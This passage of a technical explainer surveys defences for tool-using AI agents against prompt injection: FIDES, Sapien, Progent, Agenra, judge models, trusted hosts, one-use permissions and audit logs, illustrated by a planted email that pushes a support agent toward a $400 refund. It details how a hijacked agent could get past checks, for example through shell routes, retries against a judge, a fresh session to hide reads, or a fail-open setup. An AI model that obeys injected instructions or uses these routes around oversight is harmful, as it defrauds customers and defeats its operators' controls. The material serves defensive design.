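| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, against 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% with no protection. Travel is the exception to FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks. The policy lets many travel tools run in a tainted context, so the checks didn't reduce the number of travel tasks the ordinary agent completed, while GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES reached 68% on travel, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16.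 Some failures would remain with any model, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

In the attack tests, 152 injections succeeded against the unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off, and none with them on. AgentDojo's scoring had counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers reclassified them by hand. Across the planners they tested, the reclassified cases included calls that the checks had blocked, Slack messages that the policy permits, and attacks that only altered some text. The researchers had also marked a data field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. A company labelling its own data would not have a list of the attacks to work from.

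The planner in FIDES is not told the policies, and it sometimes taints itself by opening a variable it doesn't need. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) added the policies to the tool descriptions and made the planner justify opening a variable. The resulting agent, Prudentia, can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But the person is then vouching for everything in the email, including anything they overlooked.

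With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks with no human involvement, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asks before every consequential call. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many interventions as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues counted interventions only on tasks that succeeded and assumed the person approved each one, so these figures measure workload and are little evidence of how well people judge.

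### Agenra

A trusted address can still be the wrong one, since a company directory is full of trusted addresses. Agenra therefore combines labels with rules for the particular task. In its main example, an agent has to send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. The policy makes three demands:

- The body must be public, and it must come from `Sanitize`, a function that selects approved fields.
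- The recipient must match the address that one designated directory lookup returned. If a later lookup returns a different address, no send can go ahead for the rest of the task.
- The agent gets one attempt to send.

The agent refers to stored results by handles, and the checker retrieves the actual values, so the agent can't name the summary but submit the raw report. Text from another function fails the origin test even if it is identical to the summary.

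Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the core of the checker in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs about a program. They prove that use of a permission never exceeds its quota, that a checked argument comes from the function its rule names, and that an approval works only once, for one exact call. They also prove that, under further conditions, no data derived from a confidential source is sent externally unless it has passed through a trusted release step such as `Sanitize`.

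The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core. They also assume that calls run one at a time, that source labels are correct, and that tools perform only their declared effects and report every input they use. When the researchers registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, the checker let an undeclared deletion through.

The example policy also had a gap. It required the body to be output from `Sanitize` but did not restrict the input, so running `Sanitize` on a stranger's text satisfied it. The researchers closed the gap by adding a rule that the input must be the private report.

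The core deducts from the quota and uses up any approval before the tool runs, and it restores neither if the tool fails. If the mail server doesn't answer, the message may still have gone out, so restoring the quota could allow a duplicate. Leaving the quota reduced ensures that the message is sent at most once, but after a genuine failure Alice gets no report until somebody grants another attempt. Dyad, an open-source app builder whose message quota the researchers also modelled, restores the quota when a message fails. That is reasonable for a free allowance, but a payment needs more caution.

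The Lean core can also check changes to a policy. Of 51 revisions the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved every existing workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's send quota to two passes the check because every old workflow still works, but it also permits a second send.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

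All these checkers watch the calls as they come and refuse some of them. Schneider proved a limit on mechanisms of this kind: a monitor that only watches an execution and halts it can enforce safety properties and nothing else. A safety property states that some bad thing never happens. Write σ for a complete run, σ[..i] for its first i steps, and G for the set of acceptable runs. G is a safety property if

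`σ ∉ G  ⇒  there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ G`

so every unacceptable run goes wrong at some definite step, and nothing that follows can put it right. The reason for the limit is that a monitor sees one run, and only up to the present. It can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope of a good ending, because the run might stop there, and it has to refuse after a finite number of steps or not at all.

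"No refund exceeds what the customer paid" is a safety property, and the run violates it at the $400 call. "The customer eventually receives $40" is not a safety property, because however long the agent delays, its next call could still be the correct refund, so a monitor can never detect a violation. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, as Schneider notes for rules about waiting times. A monitor could then detect the missed deadline, but halting the agent still wouldn't pay the customer. An injected email can also persuade the agent to give up without any rule being broken, a limitation that Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge in their own system.

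Such a monitor also cannot guarantee perfect secrecy, because whether a run leaks information depends on what would have happened in other runs. Suppose the agent emails the customer only when the fraud note is clean. The email contains nothing from the note, but a customer who receives it can infer that the note is clean. FIDES stops forbidden data from being copied into a call, but it does not prevent this kind of inference. Costa and colleagues say that preventing it would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible write after any secret read, which is close to the two-state rule that blocked all email.

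A more powerful monitor, one that can suppress and insert actions, can enforce some rules about what must eventually happen, as Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). At the support desk, it might issue the $40 itself if the agent finishes without doing so, but it would then need its own way to establish that the customer is owed the money. Their model also assumes that inserted actions always take place, whereas a real payment request can time out.

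The other way around the limit is to examine the program before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues do this for CaMeL. They convert its program into a finite set of states and use a model checker, a tool that explores every path through those states, to test rules such as "every ticket that is opened is eventually closed". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the program before any tool runs. The method relies on CaMeL's restricted form of Python, but even that has features that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes as obstacles to analysis, including dynamic typing and control flow through exceptions. The method also has to approximate loops, so the checker may reject some safe programs.

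For the refund, such a check could show that every path through the program contains the call to `create_refund`. CaMeL's policy might still deny that call at run time, or the payment system might fail to carry it out, so somebody has to look at the order afterwards to know whether the customer got the $40.

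## Writing the policy and handling calls it cannot settle

The refund policy in Cedar suits an agent with one narrow job, but no single set of rules suits a general-purpose assistant whose tasks range from summarising an inbox to paying a bill. If the rules forbid payments, the assistant cannot pay the bill, but if they permit payments, an attacker can steal money by planting an email that the assistant reads while summarising the inbox.

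An operator can write rules that hold for every task, such as the refund limit. Software can also take limits from the user's request, as Oracle A-Team's prototype does when it locks in a request to see a sales report. A language model can also write a policy for the task before it has seen any text an outsider could have planted. Task limits usually need a model too, because users make requests in ordinary language that must be turned into rules.

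Operator-written rules are the easiest to review, but they cover only what the operator foresaw. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM with several kinds of operator rule. One kind, the intent guard, stops a task when the user's request matches certain keywords or descriptions. In the paper's demonstration, it blocks "delete every contact in CRM" before the agent has planned anything. The paper then considers the case where an attacker has found a paraphrase the guard misses, which leaves a later check on the tool call to prevent the damage.

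### Sapien: a new policy for every task

Sapien, by Tiffany and colleagues at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, goes from a user's prompt to an enforced policy in five steps:

1. A generator model receives the user's prompt and the documentation of the available tools. No email, web page or order record reaches it, so a planted passage can't influence the rules.
2. The generator drafts a policy and explains it. A second call to the model checks the draft for faults, such as a missing read-only tool, and outputs the final version.
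3. Software converts the policy into a set of states, with permitted calls leading from one state to the next. The agent also gets a copy of the policy to plan by.
4. Before each tool call, software looks for a permitted step from the current state whose conditions the arguments meet. If there is none, it denies the call and tells the agent which condition failed.
5. When a permitted call returns, software stores any result the policy needs later and moves to the next state.

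A policy for the refund might look like this in Sapien's notation:

```
( get_order(order=4817)@o .
  create_refund(order=4817,
                amount=PREDICATE(within_balance),
                destination=PREDICATE(original_method)) )
|| get_customer_email(order=4817)*

def within_balance(amount):
    return 0 < amount <= o.result.paid_cents - o.result.refunded_cents

def original_method(destination):
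    return destination == o.result.payment_method
```

The dot means "then" and the star means "any number of times". The double bar lets its two sides interleave, so the agent may read the customer's email at any point. `@o` stores the order record for the two Python functions to use.

If the agent tries to issue a refund before looking up the order, Sapien denies the call because the lookup has to come first. After the lookup, the injected $400 call fails both functions. A $40 refund to the original card passes, and a second refund fails because the policy allows only one refund.

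Some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list", refer to a document that contains the tasks. CaMeL cannot plan for these requests. Sapien's first policy for this example permits only fetching the list, followed by a placeholder. The generator then reads the list and writes the rest of the policy. Tiffany and colleagues accept this exception to the isolation in step 1 because the user has delegated the instructions to the list. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore shape the policy.

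### Testing policies against a hijacked agent

Security tests usually plant an injection and count how often the agent obeys it, so a cautious model can make a weak policy look good. Tiffany and colleagues instead assume the attacker already controls the agent, and ask whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They also assume the attacker can fool every model judge, and that a placeholder filled from attacker-controlled text permits everything.

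Three automated checks settle most cases. An attack fails if the policy forbids a tool it needs, and succeeds if the policy permits a known attack sequence or if an adversarial agent finds a new one. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand.

They paired AgentDojo's 97 tasks with its attacker goals to get 949 attacks. Their second benchmark, Toolathlon, has 108 longer tasks across 32 applications. It has no attacker goals, so they wrote 212 attacks aimed at the tools and data each task uses. As a baseline, they used a list of permitted tools that a model writes for each task.

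| Benchmark and models | Attacks ruled out by tool list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 22.5% to 35.0% | 62.5% to 85.0% |

A tool list does poorly on Toolathlon because the attacks there use tools that the task needs. Sapien can restrict how the agent uses those tools, but with Gemini 3.8 Flash it still left about 35% of the attacks possible. On each benchmark, over 80% of the remaining attacks depended on meaning, which code cannot check. Usually the attacker wanted to change the content of something the agent had to write, such as a report or message.

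The policies had little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without a policy, depending on the model. On the full Toolathlon suite, its success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien, including 148 seconds to write the policy, compared with 548 seconds without Sapien. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time.

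These results also depend on tools with a narrow purpose. The researchers removed Toolathlon's tool for running arbitrary Python from every agent they compared, because a condition on a tool's arguments can't easily limit what a piece of code will do.

### Progent: free to narrow, approval to widen

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, also have a model write the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Progent's rules compare arguments with fixed values or patterns, whereas Sapien's can refer to a result that hasn't arrived yet. Progent therefore rewrites the policy as the agent learns more:

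1. After a tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need a change. It sees the request, the tools and the call, but not the result.
2. If so, the model proposes a new policy, and this time it does see the result, which may contain planted text.
3. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, compares the new policy with the old one.
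4. If the new policy permits nothing that the old one denied, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

Write A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

Progent combines forbid and allow rules as Cedar does. For each tool, the solver searches for arguments that P′ would allow and P would not. If it finds any, the change counts as an expansion, even if P′ also removes other permissions. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

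In the refund case, the rule for `create_refund` might develop like this:

| What has happened | Proposed rule for refunds | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a refund on order 4817 | Order 4817, any amount, any destination | None: this is the first policy |
| The agent reads the order record | Order 4817, at most $40, original card | Narrower: takes effect |
| The agent reads the planted email | Order 4817, at most $400, any destination | Wider: needs approval |

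The order of events matters because the agent might read the planted email first, while the rule still allows any amount and destination. A fooled model could then propose allowing only a $400 refund to the stranger's account. Because this proposal narrows the policy, it takes effect automatically, and the policy then permits the theft and blocks the customer's refund. Monotonic confinement still holds because the first policy already permitted the theft, so the protection it provides depends on how strict that first policy is.

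On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with gpt-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On ASB, another prompt injection benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing and the 1.0% reflects how well gpt-4o wrote and updated the rules. Without updates, the first policy had already reduced the rate to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest attack success rate of the fully automatic settings.

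Progent's 1.0% is not comparable with the 5% to 7% of AgentDojo attacks that Sapien's policies left possible. Progent's figure counts attacks that succeeded against a live model, which often ignored the injection even without a defence. Sapien's counts attacks that its policies would allow if the model followed every injection.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may relax its rules when a tool result contains hostile text. The paper appears to describe an earlier version of Progent that lacked the solver check. With the check, a relaxation cannot pass unnoticed, but it still takes effect if the approver approves it.

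### Exact enforcement of a wrong rule

Sapien and Progent both apply their rules deterministically, but a model wrote the rules. Here are two refund rules, in Sapien's notation, that a generator could plausibly produce:

```
create_refund(order=4817)

create_refund(order=4817, amount=4000, destination="card")
```

The first is too broad because it fixes the order but leaves the amount and destination open, so the injected $400 call passes every time. The second is too narrow. The user mentioned "her card", but the order record stores the payment method as `card_8841`, so the check denies the correct $40 refund on every attempt.

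Tiffany and colleagues found that some generated rules were too broad and others too narrow. One rule specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but did not restrict the new recipient. Another misspelled a parameter's name, which left the real parameter unrestricted. A third was too narrow because it required "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's prompt, when the database had "London Luxury".

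An agent can sometimes work around a rule that is too narrow. On Toolathlon, the agent resolved 84% of denied actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 denials led to a permitted call, because the rules mostly blocked the one action the task required, such as changing a payment.

Software can catch some bad rules before the task starts. Tiffany and colleagues point out that comparing each rule with the tool's schema would have exposed the misspelled parameter. The schema doesn't show that a refund needs a limit on its amount, so the first rule above would pass this check. A person could read every generated policy, and Progent has a setting for this, but doing so removes much of the benefit of generating them.

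Operator-written rules are a more reliable backstop if a call must satisfy both them and the generated task policy. The Cedar policy would then deny the $400 refund even if the generated policy allowed it. How a system combines the two sets of rules therefore needs checking. Progent applies the operator's policy first and uses the task policy only for calls that the operator's rules neither allow nor forbid. The task policy therefore cannot override the operator's rules, even to block a call they allow. If the operator added a general permit for small refunds, the agent could issue them even when its task was to summarize an inbox. In Progent, the operator should set a refund ceiling with a forbid rule and leave the permission to the task policy, which is the opposite of the safer arrangement in Cedar.

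### Asking a person

Some calls depend on facts that no rule can check. Suppose a customer writes that she has closed the card she paid with and asks for her $40 refund on a new one. Refusing all refunds to new cards would be unfair to honest customers, but allowing them all would let anyone who can send an email redirect a refund. The policy can instead return "escalate", which holds the call pending a further check.

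In CUGA, the agent writes code to carry out its plan, and software scans the code for tools the operator has marked as sensitive. If it finds one, it pauses the run until a person approves. In the demonstration, this check stops the agent from dropping a database after the paraphrased request has passed the intent guard.

Shlomov and colleagues report large gains in task success with the whole policy system, for example from 49.2% to 82.3% on 26 business tasks using the open-weights model GPT-OSS-120B. Based on a separate test on the same tasks, they attribute the improvement to step-by-step guidance, warnings about unreliable tools and a rule to decline unsupported questions, so the gains aren't evidence about approvals.

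An approval is only useful if the reviewer sees what will happen. An agent that has read a planted email might ask, "May I refund the customer for order 4817?", and a reasonable employee would say yes to that question whatever account the money was going to. Software should build the request from the call itself and from the company's records:

| Detail | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund on order 4817 |
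| Amount | $40.00; the customer paid $40.00 and has had no refund |
| Destination | New card ending 2207; she paid with the card ending 8841 |
| Source of the destination | Incoming email, untrusted |
| Reason for review | The destination differs from the original payment method |

The source is the detail most likely to change the decision. An employee who sees that the new card came from an email knows to confirm it by calling the phone number in the customer's account before approving, because a reply to the email might go to an attacker.

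The approval must also apply to this exact call. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification from a Chinese security company, lists several ways a decision can become outdated before the action runs. The agent may change an argument, the supporting evidence may expire, somebody may replace the policy, or the approval may cover an earlier version of the call. A colleague could also refund the $40 by hand while the request waits in a queue.

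Under the specification, a decision covers one call with every argument filled in, and any change that matters to the decision requires denial or a fresh decision. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence cannot support an approval, so a reviewer who hasn't answered has not agreed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that none of this establishes that the evidence is true. If the employee misreads the screen, the binding faithfully preserves the mistake. (The trusted host has to make sure that the approved call is the one that runs.)

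### How much reviewing people can do

Frequent requests can cause approval fatigue, where reviewers approve without reading. Sapien avoids adding requests by returning denials to the agent, though a company can still put a confirmation step after it for irreversible actions. Progent asks only about updates that expand the policy, which made up 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo. At that rate, an agent that triggers a thousand policy updates a day would still produce 60 requests.

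Shi and colleagues simulated two extreme users instead of testing real reviewers under this load. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time with a user who approves everything and never with a careful one. They defined the careful user as somebody who never gives a payment tool unlimited recipients and always rejects a malicious address, so the zero follows almost directly from that definition. The other extreme is more informative, because attack success rose only slightly even when the policy writer read planted instructions to permit all tools and the simulated user approved every change.

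That result is encouraging about gpt-4o as a policy writer on AgentDojo. But when the policy writer proposes a harmful expansion, the person is Progent's last check, and the experiment did not measure how often a tired employee would catch it. Prudentia's workload figures don't measure this either.

Until somebody measures this with real reviewers, the safest course is to make requests rare. Repeated approvals of the same harmless call usually mean the policy needs a new rule.

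### Asking another model

A second language model can also examine a call before it runs. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a commercial version, which Google offers as a preview. Companies write their rules in plain English, and a model applies them without first translating them into a policy language. The check works as follows:

1. The agent's traffic to its model passes through a gateway, which intercepts each response that contains a tool call.
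2. The gateway sends the call to a policy engine, along with the user's prompt, the conversation and the company's rules.
3. A judge model checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules.
4. If the call passes both checks, the response goes on to the agent. Otherwise the engine replaces it with a denial message and the call never runs.

Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* gives the example of a finance team's agent. The company's one rule restricts unreleased quarterly results to internal addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. When a document contains hidden instructions to delete some draft forecasts, the judge also denies the deletion, because the user didn't ask for it.

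The case for judges is that much of what companies care about depends on meaning, like the requirements in the airline policy that depend on the conversation. A fixed rule can check that an email goes to the right person but not whether its text reveals the reason for a fraud investigation. A judge can read the text of every message.

The case against starts with inconsistency. In a statement that Help Net Security quotes, a Google engineer says that verdicts "may vary" because the model is probabilistic, and recommends reviewing them in a dry run before enforcing them. An agent that retries can turn a small error rate into a large one. If a judge wrongly allows a bad call with probability p, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

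`1 − (1 − p)^n`

With p = 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. Real attempts are not fully independent, but an attacker can reword the request each time. Software should therefore record each denial and limit further attempts at the same action.

A judge can also be misled, because it has to read the conversation, which may contain the planted email. Tiffany and colleagues let Sapien's policies ask a judge narrow questions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, and show it only the two texts. This gives an attacker fewer ways to influence the judge, but they still assume in their security tests that every such judge is fooled. Judges can also be too cautious. One rejected a legitimate change to a rent "standing order" because the database listed the order as a single payment.

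Google's judge also does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece, so Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires agents to call their models without streaming. The company running the agents must also list the request path of every model service they use, so that the gateway can identify the traffic to send for evaluation. A developer who turns on streaming or adds a service without listing it could take an agent outside the check, which would violate Anderson's requirement that every access go through the monitor.

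Some of Google's examples, such as refund limits of $75 and $80, don't need a judge because they only compare two numbers. Cedar would give the same answer every time, and it could compare the amount with the order record. Google's judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules, so the company has to put any other fact a rule depends on into the instructions.

### Which check for which call

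The support agent's calls could be divided like this:

| Proposed call | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 to the original card | Fixed rules: allow | The order record settles it |
| Refund $400 to another account | Fixed rules: deny | The order record settles it |
| Refund $40 to a new card | A person | Somebody has to confirm who owns the card, and the payment is hard to reverse |
| Email the customer about the refund | Fixed rules on the recipient, then a judge on the text | The meaning matters, and there are too many messages for people to read |

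An email can also do lasting harm. If it might contain something as sensitive as the fraud note, labels that track where data came from should block the note before the judge reads the email.

The judge and the employee should see only calls that the fixed rules have not already denied, so that neither can release the $400, however convincing the email is.

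## The trusted host that carries out the call

The checks described so far produce a verdict but don't enforce it. Suppose the refund policy denies the injected $400 call, but the support agent also has a shell tool, and its process can read the company's payment key. The model can then write a shell command that sends the same refund straight to the payment system. The rule for `create_refund` doesn't apply to shell commands, so the refund still goes through.

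Agents often have such extra routes. An agent process on a laptop typically inherits its user's network access, files and in-memory credentials, as Ableidinger (2026) points out in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*. Das lists a raw HTTP client, a browser, a shell and a file write among the ways to produce an effect without using the tool that the policy guards. The draft requires that each route either apply the same check or be unable to produce the effect.

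Scripts are especially hard to check. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) presents a design for running agents safely, with an open-source implementation, and acknowledges that the design checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. A compromised agent could write a harmful script in one call and run it in another, and both calls might pass.

A correct verdict is also no use if the call or the order record changes afterwards. The agent's process may send $400 after the policy approved $40, or the record may change between the check and the payment. The trusted host is meant to prevent both problems. Only the host can have a call executed, and it sends exactly the call that passed the check.

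### From proposal to record

For the correct $40 refund, the host works through seven steps:

1. **Receive.** The host takes the proposed call from the agent's process and looks up in its own records which agent and session it belongs to.
2. **Canonicalise.** It puts the arguments into canonical form: order 4817, 4,000 cents, `card_8841`.
3. **Check.** The policy compares this form with the order record and returns "allow".
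4. **Reserve.** The host sets aside $40 of the order's refundable balance, so that no other refund can claim it.
5. **Issue a permission.** The host creates a permission that works once, for this exact call, and expires after a minute.
6. **Dispatch.** Immediately before sending, the host confirms that the call still matches the permission, marks the permission as used, and sends the call on through the broker that holds the payment key.
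7. **Record.** It logs the call, the verdict, the permission and the payment system's reply.

After step 2, the host should discard the model's original text and send the canonical form, which removes ambiguity. For example, JSON text can contain the field `amount` twice, and programs differ on which value they keep. If the policy check reads $40 and the payment system reads $400 from the same text, the system will pay $400 when the check approved only $40.

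### Two refunds at the same moment

Suppose the agent proposes the $40 refund, loses its connection, and proposes it again. Two copies of the host's software handle the two calls at the same time, without step 4:

| Moment | First call | Second call | "Refunded so far" in the order record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the record | | $0 |
| 2 | | Reads the record | $0 |
| 3 | Passes the policy | Passes the policy | $0 |
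| 4 | Pays $40 | Pays $40 | $0 |
| 5 | Writes $0 + $40 | | $40 |
| 6 | | Writes $0 + $40 | $40 |

The customer now has $80, and the record shows $40. Both verdicts were correct for the state they were based on. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. Checking again just before the payment shortens the gap but doesn't close it, and Wu and colleagues explicitly rule out a recheck that allows another operation before the effect.

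One fix is an atomic reservation, meaning one that the database carries out as a single indivisible step. The order record gets a field for money that the host has promised but not yet paid:

```
UPDATE orders
SET reserved_cents = reserved_cents + 4000
WHERE id = 4817
  AND refunded_cents + reserved_cents + 4000 <= paid_cents;
```

For the first call, 0 + 0 + 4,000 does not exceed the 4,000 cents paid, so the reservation succeeds. For the second, the total is 0 + 4,000 + 4,000 = 8,000, which exceeds the amount paid, so the statement changes nothing and the host denies the call. Once the payment system confirms the first refund, the host moves the $40 from "reserved" to "refunded". If the payment system definitely refuses the refund, the host releases the $40.

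The other fix is a version number that goes up whenever the record changes. Both calls read version 7, and each may reserve money only if the version is still 7:

```
UPDATE orders
SET reserved_cents = reserved_cents + 4000, version = 8
WHERE id = 4817 AND version = 7;
```

The first call succeeds. The second finds version 8, so the host has to reread the record and rerun the policy. The policy will then deny the refund, as long as its rule subtracts both reserved and refunded money.

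A reservation protects only the conditions in its own statement, so the one above would miss a dispute opened on order 4817 after the policy check. The version test catches that change, but it also forces a new check even when someone only corrects the delivery address. Neither method works if refunds can be made without updating the order record. If an employee refunds the customer by hand on the payment company's website, no field in the record changes, and the host will pay the refund again.

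### A permission for one exact call

The permission from step 5 is tied to the call by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. Let c be the canonical call that passed the policy and H the hash function. When the host is about to send a call c′, it requires

`H(c′) = H(c)`

Changing 4,000 cents to 40,000, or one card to another, gives a different hash, and the host refuses to send the call.

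The hash protects only what the canonical form contains. If c leaves out the currency or the server address, somebody can change either without changing the hash. Das gives the example of an approved tool server replaced by another that advertises the same tool name. The draft therefore ties a permission to the arguments, the tool, the destination and the component that will make the call. Wu and colleagues caution that no schema can be guaranteed to list every field with a real-world effect.

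A matching hash doesn't prove approval, since anyone who knows the call can compute it. The host has to keep permissions in its own database or sign them, so that a compromised agent can't forge them.

In Wu and colleagues' specification, a permission (an "execution grant") begins as issued and can change state only once, to consumed, expired or revoked. Each permission carries a nonce, a number that identifies it, but a nonce alone does not prevent replay, the repeated use of one permission. Two servers could receive the same nonce and both accept it before either has recorded its use. They need a single shared record in which only one server can change "issued" to "consumed". If somebody revokes a permission during dispatch, the first change to reach that record, whether to "revoked" or "consumed", stands.

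Expiry limits how long an old decision can do damage. Under the specification, a permission can't outlast anything it depends on, so if a manager's approval ends at noon, the permission does too. It also becomes invalid if the policy version or the recorded facts change, even if the new verdict would be the same. In the worked example, a transfer of 7,500 USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar), those facts include the account's balance, so another payment from the account would force a new decision. On a busy account, the same transfer could need checking many times.

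A one-use permission prevents a second use of the same approval, but it would not have prevented the double refund, because the host would have issued a separate permission for each call and used each one once. The reservation prevents two approvals from spending the same $40.

Wu and colleagues, like Das, require the host to consume the permission and produce the effect in one indivisible step. That is feasible when both happen in the same database, but the host's database can't include a refund made through an outside payment company in its transaction. If the host crashes just after marking the permission as used, its records won't show whether the money was sent. Read strictly, the specification would deny such a refund unless the payment company offered some matching conditional operation. Most hosts will have to accept weaker protection. Marking the permission as used before requesting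 the refund rules out a second payment under it, and an idempotency key lets the payment company recognise a repeated request.

### Where to put the check

AARM, the specification by Errico, compares several places for the check. Three of them are a hook inside the agent framework, a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the operating system or network around the agent:

| Place | What it can inspect | What it misses | What a compromised agent process could alter |
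|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the framework | The user's request, the conversation and every argument | Tools that run outside the hooked code | The hook itself, its memory and its verdicts |
| Gateway | Tool names, arguments and results that pass through it | Shell commands, local files and direct connections; the user's request, unless something passes it on | The calls it sends and any claims about their context, but not the rules |
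| Operating system or network | Files opened, programs started and connections made | What an action means, and the contents of encrypted traffic | Nothing in the rules, short of a flaw in the operating system, though it can misuse any permitted connection |

A hook has the most detailed information but is the easiest to defeat. *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of this type, a plugin for the open-source agent OpenClaw. AgentWard's design for the execution stage also includes an operating-system monitor, which can detect activity that the plugin misses.

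Errico's threat model treats the agent framework as untrusted, so a hook puts the checker inside the software it is supposed to guard against. Errico rates a hook's resistance to bypass as medium, compared with high for a gateway and very high for an operating-system monitor. These ratings rest on reasoning rather than measurement, but their order is plausible. A hook can still catch many accidental errors by a model whose process nobody has taken over.

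Running outside the agent's process protects a gateway's rules, but its record of earlier calls may be less secure. AARM's gateway groups calls by a session identifier that it takes from each request. If the agent's process can choose that identifier, a compromised agent could read the fraud note and then start a "new" session that has no record of the reading. The host should therefore assign the identifier itself.

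An operating-system monitor is hard to bypass, but it reveals little about what an agent is doing. For example, a $40 refund and a $400 refund both appear as an encrypted connection to the same address. AARM therefore doesn't accept such a monitor as sufficient on its own.

For the support agent, a gateway and a network rule would make up for each other's weaknesses. The network rule would let the agent's machine connect only to the model provider and the gateway, and let only the gateway reach the payment system. This rule needs no refund logic, since it only restricts connections. The gateway can apply the refund policy without the conversation because the policy uses only the call and the order record. A policy that depended on the user's request would need a trusted application to pass that request to the gateway.

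Parallax runs the agent and the engine in separate operating-system processes. The agent process holds the conversation and may contact only the model provider and the engine. The engine checks each proposed call and contains the code for all the tools. A compromised agent process can propose any call but can't edit the checker. However, the engine is large because it includes file, shell, network and browser tools as well as a web server, whereas Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to analyse completely. A flaw in the browser tool would be in the same process as the checker's rules.

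A company that uses an agent on a vendor's servers controls none of these places. AARM calls for vendors to contact the company's policy service before every tool call and wait for its response. The company must then trust the vendor to do so on every path. If the vendor offers no such connection, the company can still check calls at the tools it owns.

### When the check doesn't answer

A policy server will sometimes crash or respond too late. A host that fails open runs the call anyway, and one that fails closed refuses it. Failing open is dangerous because an attacker who can overload the policy server can switch off the policy.

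AARM's first requirement forbids any mode that bypasses the policy in this way, but its description of framework hooks makes the behaviour configurable and only recommends failing closed. One configuration choice could therefore make an otherwise conforming product break the requirement, so a buyer should test the installation by stopping the policy server and sending a call.

A system that refuses calls during a crash can still fail open in smaller ways. Cedar skips a prohibition that causes an error, as with the missing `under_dispute` field. Parallax blocks a call if any of its checks crashes, but one of those checks is a language model with a default limit of 100 evaluations a day. When the limit runs out, Parallax falls back on its earlier checks. In Fokou's tests, the model stopped 73 of 280 attacks that the earlier checks had not blocked. Whether those attacks would get through after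 the limit depends on what the engine does with a call that was waiting for the model. The engine should deny such a call to be safe.

Failing closed also causes problems. Customers wait for refunds during an outage, and staff may come under pressure to disable the check. Das reduces these problems by separating calls according to their consequences. A telephone agent may look up an account under a permission prepared in advance, but a timeout must never result in a charge. Refusing a call can itself do harm. If an agent isolates hacked computers, denying its call leaves the intruder connected, so the company needs a way for an employee to isolate them by hand.

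### Audit records

The host should write to its log before and after it dispatches a call. If it writes only afterwards, a crash during a payment leaves no trace that it tried to pay. AARM's receipts record the action, its context, the decision and the outcome, and the specification requires them to be tamper-evident, so later changes can be detected.

Parallax does this with a hash chain. Each entry eₙ is stored with a hash that also covers the previous hash:

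`hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)`

Changing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, so the latest hash must also be stored on a separate system. Parallax's agent process has no access to the log.

One of Das's tests for a working deployment is that every high-risk tool call has a consumed permission. The host's log doesn't include calls that bypassed the host, so an auditor applying this test should start from the payment company's list of refunds and look for each one in the log. Any refund without a consumed permission there bypassed the host.

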